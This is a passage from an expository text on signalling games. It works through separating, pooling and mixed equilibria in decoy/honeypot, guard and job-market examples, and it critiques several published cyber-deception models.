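*Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) studies a situation close to the guard game. Attackers who want money prefer less protected targets, other things being equal, so well-protected targets can deter them by signalling their protection.

A defender's spending on protection can itself be a signal, and it may reveal weakness. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007), a defender divides its resources among sites before an attacker, such as a terrorist group, picks a target. Extra protection for a vulnerable site reduces the loss from an attack there, but it also reveals to the attacker which site is vulnerable. Powell finds that the defender generally pools, spending the same way however vulnerable the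 sites are, if an extra unit of spending protects the more vulnerable sites no better than the others. If it protects them better, the benefit may outweigh the need for secrecy, and spending can then reveal vulnerability.

*Deception-Based Game Theoretical Approach to Mitigate DoS Attacks* (Çeker, Zhuang and colleagues, 2016) gives a clear case of separation. It builds on Carroll and Grosu's honeypot model by adding costs to the disguise, and applies the model to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server so that legitimate users cannot reach it. A normal server that poses as a honeypot incurs a signalling cost $c_s$ and serves its customers less well, so the value of its service falls from $v_1R_d$ to $v_2R_d$, where $R_d$ is its service rate. A honeypot that poses as a normal server also incurs $c_s$, and its running costs rise from $v_4R_d$ to $v_3R_d$, partly because it has to send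 real customers on to a working server.

Suppose that labels are honest and the attacker attacks only normal servers. An attack costs a normal server $c_c$, and observing an attack on a honeypot is worth $b_o$. After some rearrangement, the two no-deviation conditions are

$$c_s + (v_1 - v_2)R_d \ge c_c \quad\text{and}\quad c_s + (v_3 - v_4)R_d \ge b_o.$$

These conditions have the same form as the thresholds of 11 and 5 in the decoy game. The full cost of disguise, including lost service, must be at least the damage from an attack for a normal server, and at least the value of being attacked for a honeypot. The attacker must also find it worthwhile to attack a server it knows to be normal. Çeker and colleagues set the damage from an attack, $c_c$, to 4,000 units and the signalling cost, $c_s$, to 50, so lost service must make up at least the other 3,950.

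Because lost service grows with the service rate, honest labels should appear when the defender's rate is high. In their calculations, the defender stops using disguise when the attacker's rate is below roughly half the defender's, though they note this may depend on their settings. Part of that region is less interesting because the attacker leaves every server alone there, so the defender has no reason to disguise any.

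Çeker and colleagues also list two equilibria with reversed labels, in which normal servers pose as honeypots and honeypots pose as normal servers. Both require $v_2$ to be greater than $v_1$, which means that a server would serve its customers better in disguise. This contradicts their own description of the disguise as reducing service. If $v_1$ is greater than $v_2$, the reversed labels fail as they do in the decoy game.

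The imitation test can also overturn a published result. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) studies a defender who can claim to have spent on short-term measures such as police patrols, claim to have spent on lasting defences, or say nothing. One example has two periods, and the defender's short-term spending is either weak or strong. An attack succeeds with probability 1/3 against a weak defender and 1/5 against a strong one. A successful attack reduces the defender's payoff by 20, and attacking reduces the attacker's payoff by 4.

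In the equilibrium they report, both types spend on short-term measures. The weak type truthfully discloses this at no cost, and the strong type pays 1 to keep its spending secret. The attacker attacks both types in the first period and only the weak type, which disclosed its spending, in the second.

If the weak type now chooses secrecy, its payoff falls by 1, but the attacker takes it for the strong type and does not attack a second time. The second attack would have reduced its payoff by 20/3 on average, or 6 after the model's 10% discount for the later period. The weak type gains 5 by imitating the strong type, so this is not a separating equilibrium. The error seems to arise because the algorithm recalculates the attacker's belief for every combination of signals. When the weak type switches to secrecy, the algorithm treats the two types as sending the same signal and returns the attacker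 to its prior belief, as if the attacker had noticed the switch. In a correct test, the attacker keeps the beliefs that go with the proposed equilibrium.

### More messages than types

With two types and two messages, a separating equilibrium uses both messages, so Bayes' rule determines the receiver's belief after each one. With three messages, there are six ways to assign different messages to the two types, and each leaves one message unused. The equilibrium then also needs a reply to the unused message that is a best response under some belief about the sender's type and gives neither type a reason to send that message.

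For example, suppose the disguise costs in the decoy game are raised to 12 for a real machine and 6 for a decoy. Both costs exceed their thresholds, so honest labelling is an equilibrium when machines can only look real or like decoys. Now suppose the defender can also leave the display blank, at no cost to either type. Let $q$ be the probability that the attacker attacks a machine with a blank display.

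A real machine gets −10 with its honest label and would get $1 - 11q$ with a blank display, so it gains by switching unless $q = 1$. A decoy gets 0 with its honest label and would get $5q$ with a blank display, so it gains by switching unless $q = 0$. No single reply stops both types from switching, so honest labelling fails whatever the attacker believes about blank displays.

The four assignments that use the blank display also fail, because whichever type has the other display can switch to the blank one for free and get the reply it prefers. Reversed labels still fail for the same reason as before. Adding a free third message therefore removes the game's only separating equilibrium.

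The equilibrium can survive if a blank display is costly enough. If it costs a real machine $b_R$ and a decoy $b_D$, deterring real machines requires $q \ge 1 - b_R/11$ and deterring decoys requires $q \le b_D/5$. Some value of $q$ between 0 and 1 meets both conditions only if

$$\frac{b_R}{11} + \frac{b_D}{5} \ge 1.$$

For example, with costs of 6.6 and 3, any $q$ from 0.4 to 0.6 works. The attacker is willing to mix this way only at the break-even belief, so it must believe that a machine with a blank display is a decoy with probability exactly 15/37.

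The separating equilibrium is much less fragile in the guard game. Both types want to avoid an attack, so when $k$ is at least 2 the attacker can protect the equilibrium by attacking after any third message, provided that a weak defender doesn't prefer that message to hiding. Attacking is a best reply if the attacker believes that the sender is weak with probability at least one half, and perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows that belief.

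## Testing for a pooling equilibrium and the beliefs that support it

In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so at least one message goes unused, even when there are only two. The receiver still needs a reply to each unused message, and the equilibrium holds only if no type would gain by switching to one, given that reply. Most of the work in testing a pooling equilibrium is therefore checking the replies to unused messages.

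### The procedure

The test for a proposed pooling equilibrium, or pool, runs as follows.

1. Assign the same message to every type.
2. Set the receiver's belief after that message equal to the prior.
3. Find the receiver's best reply under that belief, and write down what each type gets.
4. Take an unused message. For each type, find the replies that would leave it no better off than it already is.
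5. Look for a single reply that passes for every type and is best for the receiver under at least one belief. If there is none, discard the pool.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for any other unused message, then start again with the next candidate for the common message.

Game Theory 101's *Off-the-Path Beliefs* does the middle steps with beliefs instead of replies. It finds the beliefs that stop each type from deviating, then keeps those that work for all types. Both versions give the same answer, but replies are easier to handle when the receiver may mix, because many replies are then best under the same belief.

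Step 3 needs fresh work for each candidate if the message changes the receiver's payoffs, as in the model with quiet and busy machines.

The handout from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a case with two equally likely types. The first type always sends R, so the types can pool only on R. After R, the receiver expects a payoff of 2 from replying U and 1 from replying D, so it chooses U. The second type then gets a payoff of $x$, which the handout sets to 2.

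The unused message is L. Let $\lambda$ be the receiver's belief that L came from the first type. After L, the receiver's expected payoff is $\lambda$ from U and $1-\lambda$ from D. The second type would get 4 from L if the receiver answered U and 2 if the receiver answered D. It stays with R only if the receiver answers L with D for certain, which is a best reply when $\lambda$ is at most 0.5. At 0.5 the receiver is indifferent but must still choose D for certain. The game therefore has one pair of pooling strategies, supported by any $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5.

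The handout leaves the reader to find the values of $x$ for which no pool exists. The least the second type can get from L is 2, so the pool on R exists whenever $x$ is at least 2. The separating equilibrium exists whenever $x$ is at most 2. The game therefore always has at least one of these equilibria, and it has both when $x = 2$.

### Free labels in the decoy game

The attacker's break-even belief in this game is 15/37, or about 0.405. In general, if attacking the right type gains $G$ and attacking the wrong type loses $L$, the break-even belief is

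$$\mu^* = \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

For example, on a network of 22 real machines and 15 decoys, an attacker who attacks everything gains $22 \times 15 = 330$ and loses $15 \times 22 = 330$.

When all the machines carry the same label, the attacker believes that each one is a decoy with probability $d$, the share of decoys. The attacker therefore attacks them all if $d$ is below 15/37 and leaves them all alone if it is above.

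Suppose first that disguise is free. Let $r$ be the probability that the attacker attacks a machine with the common label, and $q$ the probability that it would attack one with the unused label. A real machine gives the defender $1 - 11r$ with the common label and $1 - 11q$ with the unused one, so the defender keeps the common label only if $q \ge r$. A decoy gives $5r$ and $5q$, so the defender keeps the common label only if $q \le r$. Both conditions hold only if $q = r$, which means the attacker must be equally likely to attack under either label.

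This fixes the beliefs that support the pool.

- If $d$ is below 15/37, the attacker attacks the common label, so it must also attack the unused one. Attacking is a best reply only if the belief that a machine with the unused label is a decoy is at most 15/37.
- If $d$ is above 15/37, the attacker leaves the common label alone and must also leave the unused one alone. This requires a belief of at least 15/37.

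When decoys are scarce, the condition comes from the real machines, because the decoys are already being attacked, as the defender wants. When decoys are plentiful, it comes from the decoys, because the real machines are already safe.

*Deception by Design* states these results as Theorem 3, for what it calls the attack-favorable region, and Theorem 4, for the defend-favorable one. Its bound on the off-path belief is $\mathcal{CB}_0^R/(\mathcal{CB}_0^R + \mathcal{CB}_1^R)$, where $\mathcal{CB}_0^R$ is the attacker's gain from attacking a normal system instead of withdrawing, and $\mathcal{CB}_1^R$ is its gain from withdrawing from a honeypot instead of attacking. These gains are 15 and 22 here, so the bound is 15/37. Each theorem lists one pooling equilibrium on the label "honeypot" and one on the label "normal". Neither theorem covers the case in which $d$ is exactly 15/37, where the attacker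 may attack with any probability as long as it is the same for both labels.

Lemma 4 in the 2018 paper by Pawlick and colleagues gives a more general bound. If the receiver's reply to the common message is the one that suits type $t$, then after the unused message the receiver must assign type $t$ a probability of at least the gain from matching the other type divided by the sum of the gains from matching each type. In the decoy game, an attacker who attacks machines with the common label must believe that a machine with the unused label is real with probability at least 22/37.

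The prior always lies in the allowed range. An attacker who ignores labels holds that belief, and it supports both pools at any share of decoys. Similarly, every game with free messages has a pooling equilibrium, because no type can gain by changing its message if the receiver answers every message with the same best reply to the prior. Magazinnik, in *Dynamic Games of Incomplete Information*, applies this to a biased expert who advises a legislature. The expert sends the same report whatever the facts are, and the legislature would keep its prior after any other report too.

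The defender can also avoid unused labels. If it puts each label on half of its real machines and half of its decoys, both labels are on-path, and by Bayes' rule the attacker's belief after seeing either one equals the prior. Pawlick and colleagues count this as pooling, since the label reveals nothing. So with free labels, the pooling outcome doesn't depend on strange beliefs about unused labels.

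### The jump at 40% decoys

The attacker's payoff changes smoothly as the share of decoys, $d$, passes the break-even point, but the defender's does not. The defender's average payoff per machine is $-10(1-d) + 5d = -10 + 15d$ while the attacker attacks everything, and $1 - d$ once the attacker leaves.

| Share of decoys | Attacker's payoff from attacking everything | Attacker's choice | Defender's payoff |
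|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9 | attack | −5.5 |
| 40% | 0.2 | attack | −4 |
| 41% | −0.17 | leave | 0.59 |
| 50% | −3.5 | leave | 0.5 |

One extra percentage point of decoys raises the defender's payoff from −4 to 0.59. *Deception by Design* concludes that a defender who can choose the share of decoys should go just past the threshold and no further, since an untouched real machine is worth 1 and an untouched decoy is worth nothing. (One sentence in its discussion recommends about 40% normal systems. Its own calculation supports about 60% normal systems and 40% decoys.)

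Stopping just past the threshold is risky, though. Pawlick and Zhu point out that a malicious attacker might accept a small loss to inflict a large one. At 41% decoys, an attacker who attacks everything gives up 0.17 and lowers the defender's payoff by 4.44. The defender may also have misjudged the attacker's payoffs. If a real machine is worth 16 to the attacker instead of 15, the break-even belief rises to 16/38, or about 0.42, and the attacker will attack a network with 41% decoys.

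By comparison, a margin of safety seems to reduce the defender's payoff only slightly. Going from 41% to 50% decoys lowers that payoff by 0.09 and makes the attacker's loss from a blanket attack about twenty times as large. Most of the 0.09 drop comes from averaging the payoff over real machines and decoys together. A defender with 60 real machines gets a total payoff of 60 if the attacker leaves, however many decoys there are, so the real cost of extra decoys is the expense of running them, which these payoffs leave out.

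Xu and colleagues do include an upkeep cost, and they too find that the best share of honeypots is at a threshold. In one of their examples the threshold is about 27.9%. They simulate a share of 28.9% because two equilibria coincide at the threshold, and a small shift makes the players' learning settle on the intended one.

### When no certain reply works

Suppose the disguise costs are again 5.5 for a real machine and 1 for a decoy, and 30% of the machines are decoys. The break-even belief is still 15/37, so the attacker attacks whichever display the machines share.

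Suppose that every machine looks real. A real machine then gives the defender −10 and a decoy gives 4. The unused display is "looks like a decoy", and the attacker would attack it with probability $q$. Disguising a real machine would give the defender $1 - 5.5 - 11q$, which is no better than −10 if

$$q \ge 0.5.$$

Letting a decoy look like a decoy would give $5q$, which is no better than 4 if

$$q \le 0.8.$$

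Running through the attacker's possible beliefs about the unused display shows which of them can deliver such a reply.

| Belief that a machine with the unused display is a decoy | Attacker's reply | Real machine gets by switching (now −10) | Decoy gets by switching (now 4) | Who switches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 15/37 | attack | −15.5 | 5 | decoys |
| above 15/37 | leave | −4.5 | 0 | real machines |
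| exactly 15/37 | attack with probability $q$ | $-4.5 - 11q$ | $5q$ | nobody, if $0.5 \le q \le 0.8$ |

If the attacker is sure to attack any machine that doesn't look real, decoys drop their disguise to save its cost. If the attacker is sure to leave such machines alone, real machines disguise themselves to escape attack. Only a randomised reply can deter both, and the attacker randomises only at the break-even belief, where attacking and leaving have the same expected payoff. Pooling on "looks real" is therefore an equilibrium, but only that one belief supports it.

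A search limited to plans without randomising would miss this equilibrium. None of the sixteen pairs of such plans works, so someone might wrongly conclude that the game has no equilibrium. As Wolitzky notes, earlier results guarantee that every signalling game has at least one perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The mistake is easy to make here because all machines look real, the attacker attacks them all, and the only randomising is in the plan for a display that never appears.

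Pooling on "looks like a decoy" is not an equilibrium at 30%. The attacker would attack every machine, so the defender gets −15.5 from a disguised real machine. Removing the disguise gives the defender at least −10 whatever the attacker does next, so no attacker belief can support the pool.

In the surviving pooling equilibrium, the defender's average payoff is $0.7 \times (-10) + 0.3 \times 4 = -5.8$ and the attacker's is 3.9. If the attacker could tell the machines apart, it would attack only the real ones and average 10.5. The attacker still attacks every real machine, but the disguised decoys cut its average payoff by more than half.

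For other disguise costs, $c_R$ for a real machine and $c_D$ for a decoy, the pool on "looks real" at any share of decoys below 15/37 requires

$$1 - \frac{c_R}{11} \ \le\ q\ \le\ 1 - \frac{c_D}{5}.$$

When labels are free, both ends of the range for $q$ equal 1, so the reply is a single number and the belief has a range, the reverse of the case with costs of 5.5 and 1. The cost of disguising a decoy sets the upper limit on $q$ and so rules out a certain attack. If only real machines were costly to disguise, $q = 1$ would be allowed again. A suitable $q$ exists only if $c_R/11$ is at least $c_D/5$, meaning that disguise costs at least as much for a real machine as for a decoy, relative to the gain in each case from the attacker's change of reply.

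Above 15/37 the disguise costs of 5.5 and 1 leave no pool at all, and some type has to mix between displays.

### One exact belief or many different ones

A belief of exactly 15/37 about a label that nobody uses looks contrived, and an attacker might not plausibly hold it even if the definition allows it. But the range from 0.5 to 0.8 can also be read as the share of attackers who attack when they see that label. Suppose there are many attackers with different opinions about the label. They attack if they think it probably marks a real machine and leave if they think it probably marks a decoy. If between half and four fifths of them attack, the defender faces the same odds as before, and no attacker needs to be exactly undecided.

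*Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017) defines equilibrium so that, after an off-path message, the receiver may mix replies that are each best under a different belief. This condition is weaker than requiring the whole mixture to be best under one belief. The paper proves that all stable outcomes of its learning model, in which senders are long-lived and patient, satisfy it.

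When the attacker has only two replies, the weaker condition allows no new mixtures, because any mixture of "attack" and "leave" is already a best reply at the break-even belief. With a third reply, it can allow new ones. Suppose the attacker can also run a perfect test before deciding. At the break-even belief of 15/37, attacking blindly and leaving are both worth 0, while the test is worth $15 \times 22/37$, or about 8.9, before its cost. If the test costs less than that, no single belief makes an attacker willing to mix between attacking blindly and leaving, but a population of attackers with different beliefs could still produce that mixture.

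### More than one unused message

A pooling equilibrium must specify a reply to each unused message, and the receiver's belief after one unused message doesn't restrict its belief after another. For example, we can extend the earlier decoy game, with costs of 5.5 and 1 and 30% decoys, by adding a blank display that costs neither type anything.

The pool on "looks real" is no longer an equilibrium, because no probability $q$ of attacking blank machines keeps both real machines and decoys from switching to a blank display. A real machine now gets −10 in the pool and would get $1 - 11q$ with a blank display, so the attacker must attack every blank machine ($q = 1$) to keep it from switching. But decoys will switch unless $q$ is at most 0.8.

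A pool on the blank display takes its place. The attacker attacks the blank machines, which gives the defender −10 for a real one and 5 for a decoy. Decoys already get the most they can, so only real machines need to be deterred from switching displays. A real machine that looked real would get $1 - 11q$, so the attacker must be certain to attack that display. A real machine disguised as a decoy would get $-4.5 - 11q$, so an attack probability of 0.5 or more is enough. An attacker who keeps the prior belief that a machine on either unused display is a decoy with probability 0.3 attacks both displays, which supports the pool. The pool that existed before the free message was added needed one exact belief.

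### The two pools in the guard game

In the guard game with $k = 1$, suppose the defender is strong with probability 0.9. If both types choose the same action, the attacker's belief that the defender is weak stays at 0.1. This is below the break-even belief of one half, so the attacker leaves.

In the first pool to test, both types show their guard, which gives a strong defender 3 and a weak one 2. Let $q$ be the probability of attack after a hidden guard. A strong defender would get $2 - 2q$ by hiding, which is always less than 3. A weak one would get $3 - 2q$, which is no better than 2 if $q$ is at least 1/2.

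If both types hide their guard instead, a strong defender gets 2 and a weak one gets 3. Let $q$ be the probability of attack after a visible guard. A weak defender would get $2 - 2q$ by showing its guard, which is always less than 3, so it keeps its guard hidden. A strong one would get $3 - 2q$, so it keeps its guard hidden if $q$ is at least 1/2.

Both pools are therefore equilibria, provided that the attacker attacks with probability at least 1/2 after the unused message. To do so, the attacker must assign probability at least 1/2 to "weak". If that probability is above 1/2, the attacker always attacks, and if it is exactly 1/2, the attacker is indifferent and may attack with any probability from 1/2 to 1. Game Theory 101's *The Beer-Quiche Game* describes the same pattern in the original version, where infinitely many beliefs support each pair of pooling strategies and mixing is possible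 only at the belief that leaves the player indifferent. A full description of the pooling equilibria should give the range of beliefs along with the strategies.

Magazinnik checks the pooling equilibrium in which both types choose beer (the counterpart of showing a guard), using the belief that anyone who eats quiche is certainly weak. That belief is enough to prove that the equilibrium exists, although a 0.6 probability that they are weak would also be enough.

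Unlike the pools with free labels, these pools fail if the attacker keeps its prior after the unused message. An attacker who still thought the defender 90% likely to be strong would leave, so weak defenders would switch to hiding their guard, or strong ones to showing it. The pools therefore require the attacker to treat the unused message as a sign of weakness. That belief seems natural when the unused message is a hidden guard and odd when it is a visible one, but perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows it in both cases.

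The cost of pretence, $k$, restricts only the pool on showing a guard. A weak defender stays in that pool only if $q \ge k/2$, so the pool exists only when $k \le 2$. The pool on hiding exists for every $k$, because only strong defenders want to leave it and their payoffs don't depend on $k$. So when $k > 2$, the game still has a pooling equilibrium alongside the separating one.

The prior also matters because it affects the attacker's reply to the common message. If more than half of all defenders were weak, the attacker would attack after seeing the common message, and neither pool would be an equilibrium. A weak defender showing its guard would get 0 but could secure at least $k$ by hiding it, and a strong defender hiding its guard would get 0 but could secure at least 1 by showing it.

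### The worst-belief shortcut

In the guard game both types dislike an attack, which allows a much quicker test. We only need to check the reply to the unused message that every type likes least, among the replies that are best for the receiver under some belief. If that reply deters every type from sending the message, the pool survives it. Otherwise the pool fails, because any other such reply would give the undeterred type at least as much.

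In the guard game, the worst belief after a deviation is that the defender is certainly weak, which leads the attacker to attack. With $k = 1$, if both types show a guard, a weak defender who hides instead gets 1 rather than 2. If both types hide, a strong defender who shows a guard gets 1 rather than 2. In each pool, the other type already sends the message it prefers and has no reason to deviate, so both pools pass the test.

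The shortcut is most useful when there are many unused messages. In Spence's job market, with half of the applicants worth 1 and half worth 2, suppose everyone gets $s$ units of schooling and earns the average wage of 1.5. Every other amount of schooling is off-path, and the worst belief after any of them is that the applicant is worth 1. The best deviation is then to get no schooling and earn 1. The less productive applicants pay 1 per unit of schooling, so they stay at $s$ if $1.5 - s \ge 1$, which means $s$ can be at most 0.5. The more productive applicants pay half as much and stay if $s$ is at most 1. Any common amount of schooling up to 0.5 units is therefore a pooling equilibrium, although employers learn nothing from it about an applicant's worth, and any positive amount leaves every applicant worse off than if nobody had schooling.

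In a hiring example from Wolitzky, a firm of high, medium or low quality either hires a worker or passes, and passing gives everyone 0. A hired worker wants to match effort to the firm's quality, so the least effort is best if the firm is low quality. All three types of firm rank the worker's effort levels the same way, and with the least effort they get −2, −4 and −1 respectively from hiring. The belief that any firm that hires is low quality therefore supports an equilibrium in which no firm hires. There is no need to search through all the probabilities that the worker could assign to the three types.

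The worst reply must be one that some belief justifies. In the earlier game between an intruder and a defender, a network shutdown was the worst reply for both types of intruder, but blocking the connection was always better for the defender, so the threat of a shutdown couldn't support an equilibrium. The worst reply also may not come from certainty about the worst type. Suppose a security team permits requests that it is sure are legitimate, silently watches users whom it is sure are intruders, and suspends accounts when it can't tell. If every user would rather be watched than suspended, the worst reply is suspension, which comes from an uncertain belief. It is therefore safer to find the worst reply first and then look for a belief that justifies it.

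The shortcut works only if all types agree on which reply to the unused message is worst. A defender wants the attacker to attack a decoy but not a real machine, so no single belief is worst for both types.

Using the shortcut anyway can reject a pool that exists or accept one that doesn't. With 30% decoys and disguise costs of 5.5 and 1, each of the two extreme beliefs, "certainly real" and "certainly a decoy", gives one type a reason to switch, so testing only those beliefs would wrongly reject the pool. Testing each type against its own worst reply is too lenient. If disguise costs 1.1 for a real machine and 2 for a decoy, and every machine looks real, each type passes separately, because being attacked would deter real machines from changing their display and being ignored would deter decoys. But deterring real machines requires $q \ge 0.9$ and deterring decoys requires $q \le 0.6$. The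 attacker has only one reply to each display, which can't meet both conditions, so the pool doesn't exist.

When the types rank the receiver's replies differently, the whole range of beliefs has to be scanned. With two types, the scan moves the belief from 0 to 1, finds the receiver's best reply in each interval, and includes every mixture of the tied replies at each break-even belief. With two replies there is a single break-even belief, and the scan reduces to finding a lower and an upper limit on $q$, as in the decoy game. Requiring sequential equilibrium wouldn't shorten the scan because, as Zeng notes, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a signalling game is already a sequential equilibrium.

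### Models in which every message appears anyway

Some models have no off-path beliefs by construction. In the honeypot model of Xu and colleagues, whether a normal machine looks busy depends only on its workload, and it does so with a fixed probability $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. Both messages are therefore on-path whatever the honeypots do, and Bayes' rule determines both beliefs.

Their first regime is the closest thing to a pool that this model allows. Every honeypot looks busy, and the attacker attacks every machine, busy or quiet. A quiet machine must be normal, so attacking it is clearly worthwhile. For a busy machine, let $G$ be what the attacker gains if it turns out to be normal and $L$ what the attacker loses if it turns out to be a honeypot, both after the cost of the attack. Attacking is worthwhile if the share of honeypots on the network is at most

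$$\frac{\gamma G}{\gamma G + L}.$$

In their simulation $G$ is 30 and $L$ is 110, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ the limit on the share of honeypots is 12%. At that share, 12 of every 100 machines are busy honeypots and 44 are busy normal machines. A busy machine is therefore a honeypot with probability 12/56, or about 0.21, which is the attacker's break-even belief for busy machines. Below 12% the attacker strictly prefers to attack.

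The defender also has no reason to make the honeypots quiet. A busy-looking honeypot that attracts an attack gives the defender 15 after upkeep, while a quiet one under attack gives 5. The attacker's reply to a quiet machine is based on the normal machines that are quiet, so the check needs no assumption about what an attacker would believe after a message that never occurs.

This regime would not hold if operators could also choose how busy their normal machines look. In the simulation, the defender loses 40 when a busy normal machine is attacked and 20 when a quiet one is. Since the attacker attacks both, the operators would make every normal machine look quiet.

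## When neither exists: equilibria in which a type mixes

Suppose half of the machines are decoys, and disguise costs 5.5 for a real machine and 1 for a decoy. The decoy game then has no separating equilibrium, because both costs are too low for honest labels. It has no pooling equilibrium either. If every machine looks real, the attacker leaves them all alone, so decoys drop their disguise because it earns them nothing. If every machine looks like a decoy, the attacker also leaves them all alone. Real machines would then stay in disguise only if the attacker would attack anything that looked real with probability at least 0.5. But decoys would start posing as real if that probability were above 0.2.

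Since some equilibrium always exists, at least one type must mix between displays.

### Two indifference conditions

A player mixes only between options with the same expected payoff. In a typical semi-separating equilibrium both sides mix, so each must mix at a rate that makes the other indifferent. Game Theory 101 calls these indifference conditions the guiding principle for finding such equilibria. With two types and two messages, the search goes as follows.

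1. Choose which type mixes and which message the other type always sends. Both types send that message, so call it the shared message. Only the mixing type sends the other one.
2. Find the receiver's best reply to the message that only the mixing type sends. That message reveals the type.
3. Find the reply to the shared message that makes the mixing type indifferent between the two messages. This usually requires the receiver to mix.
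4. Find the rate at which the mixing type must send the shared message to make the receiver indifferent between its replies to it.
5. Check that both rates lie between 0 and 1 and that the other type doesn't want to switch messages.

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. Let $p$ be the prior probability of the mixing type, $x$ the probability that it sends the shared message, and $\mu^*$ the receiver's break-even belief that it faces the mixing type. Setting the belief after the shared message equal to $\mu^*$ gives

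$$\frac{px}{px + (1-p)} = \mu^* \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{\mu^*}{1-\mu^*}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

This probability is at most 1 only if $p$ is at least $\mu^*$. The mixing type must therefore be common enough that, if it always sent the shared message, the receiver would treat that message as coming from the mixing type.

According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, there are four patterns to try in step 1, since either type can mix and the other can send either message. The handout's example is an exception to step 3. One type always sends R, and the other gets exactly 2 from either message when the receiver has a fixed reply to each. That second type is already indifferent, so the receiver doesn't need to mix, and almost any mixing rate for that type gives an equilibrium. These equilibria disappear if the type's payoff from R moves slightly away from 2.

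### Half of the machines are decoys

In the equilibrium of the decoy game, real machines always look real, and decoys mix between looking real and looking like decoys. A machine that looks like a decoy must then be one, so the attacker leaves it alone and the defender gets 0.

If the attacker attacks machines that look real with probability $r$, a decoy posing as real gives the defender $5r - 1$. This equals 0 when $r = 0.2$. The attacker's break-even belief is 15/37, so the formula for $x$ gives

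$$x = \frac{15}{22}\cdot\frac{0.5}{0.5} = \frac{15}{22} \approx 0.68.$$

In a network of 22 real machines and 22 decoys, 15 decoys pose as real and 7 do not. The remaining conditions also hold.

- Of the 37 machines that look real, 15 are decoys, which is exactly the break-even share. The attacker is therefore willing to attack 20% of them.
- A decoy gives the defender 0 with either display.
- A real machine gives $1 - 11 \times 0.2 = -1.2$ if it looks real. In disguise it would escape attack but give only −4.5, so the defender doesn't disguise it.

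Both displays are on-path, so the equilibrium doesn't depend on any off-path belief.

The defender is indifferent to how many decoys pose, since each decoy is worth the same either way, but any number other than 15 would give one side a reason to change. If only 10 posed, the attacker would attack every machine that looked real, and the defender would then want all 22 decoys to pose. If 20 posed, the attacker would attack none of the machines that looked real, and posing would reduce a decoy's value by 1.

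The other three patterns fail. If real machines always posed as decoys, any machine that looked real would be a decoy. The attacker would leave it alone, so no decoy would choose to look real. If decoys always posed as real, the attacker would attack every machine that looked like a decoy, so no real machine would choose to look like one. In the last pattern, decoys are honest and real machines mix, which requires the attacker to attack with probability 0.5 when a machine looks like a decoy. A decoy would then get 2.5 from looking like a decoy and 4 from posing as real, so it would pose.

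The two types cannot both mix either. A type mixes only when the defender is indifferent between its two displays, and this depends only on the difference between the attack probabilities on machines that look real and machines that look like decoys. That difference must be 0.5 for real machines and 0.2 for decoys, so the defender cannot be indifferent for both types at once.

### The full map of the decoy game

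Each of these two numbers is a disguise cost divided by the value of a change in the attacker's reply. For a real machine the ratio is $\rho_R = c_R/11 = 5.5/11 = 0.5$, and for a decoy it is $\rho_D = c_D/5 = 1/5 = 0.2$. The equilibria depend on these ratios and on whether the share of decoys, $d$, is above or below 15/37 (about 40.5%).

| Disguise ratios | Fewer than 40.5% decoys | More than 40.5% decoys |
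|---|---|---|
| $\rho_D$ is lower than $\rho_R$ and below 1 | Pooling: every machine looks real, and the attacker attacks them all | Semi-separating: real machines look real, and decoys pose as real with probability $\frac{15(1-d)}{22d}$. The attacker attacks a share $\rho_D$ of machines that look real and no others |
| $\rho_R$ is lower than $\rho_D$ and below 1 | Semi-separating: decoys look like decoys, and real machines pose as decoys with probability $\frac{22d}{15(1-d)}$. The attacker attacks every machine that looks real and a share $1-\rho_R$ of the others | Pooling: every machine looks like a decoy, and the attacker leaves them all alone |
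| Both are above 1 | Separating: honest labels | Separating: honest labels |

For positive, unequal ratios, the table gives the only equilibrium behaviour in each cell, although the pooling equilibria also require a suitable reply to the unused display. On the left of the top row, the probability that the attacker attacks a machine that looks like a decoy must be between $\max(0, 1-\rho_R)$ and $1-\rho_D$. On the right of the middle row, the probability that it attacks a machine that looks real must be between $\rho_R$ and $\min(1, \rho_D)$.

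Costs of 5.5 and 1 belong in the top row. Costs of 1.1 for a real machine and 2 for a decoy, which ruled out pooling on "looks real" at 30% decoys, give ratios of 0.1 and 0.4 and so belong in the middle row. With these costs, real machines pose as decoys with probability $6.6/10.5$, or about 0.63, and the attacker attacks 90% of machines that look like decoys. A real machine gets −10 whether or not it poses. A decoy gets 4.5 by looking like a decoy and would get 3 by posing as real.

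If the two ratios are equal, both types are indifferent at the same time and many display rates work. This happens in the game with free labels in *Deception by Design*, where both ratios are 0. The labels there can carry some information, as long as it is never enough to change the attacker's reply. For example, an attacker facing 20% decoys attacks everything, and would still do so if one label raised the probability of a decoy to 35% and the other lowered it to 10%.

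Partly informative labels don't help the attacker in the semi-separating cells either. Whenever the attacker mixes, one of its best plans is to reply to both displays in the same way, which it could do without seeing them. Its average payoff is therefore $15 - 37d$ when the share of decoys is below 40.5% and 0 when it is above, the same as with free labels, and it earns more only when labels are honest.

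The defender's payoff does depend on the costs. With free labels and more than 40.5% decoys, the attacker leaves every machine alone and a real machine is worth 1. With costs of 5.5 and 1, a real machine is worth −1.2, because the attacker still attacks a fifth of the real ones. Adding more decoys doesn't reduce that rate, because 15 decoys still pose as real for every 22 real machines and the extra ones look like decoys.

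### A weak majority in the guard game

In the guard game, neither pooling equilibrium exists when more than half of the defenders are weak, and no separating equilibrium exists when $k$, the amount a weak defender gives up by showing a guard, is below 2. Suppose that only 30% of defenders are strong and that $k = 1$. Only weak defenders then hide their guard, so the attacker attacks whenever the guard is hidden, and hiding gives a weak defender 1. Showing the guard gives a weak defender $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the probability that the attacker attacks a shown guard. The two payoffs are equal when $r = 1/2$.

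The attacker is willing to mix when half of the defenders who show a guard are weak. If $x$ is the probability that a weak defender shows one, this requires $0.7x = 0.3$, so $x = 3/7$. Out of 100 defenders, all 30 strong ones show a guard, 30 weak ones imitate them and 40 weak ones hide. A strong defender gets 2 by showing its guard and would get 0 by hiding it.

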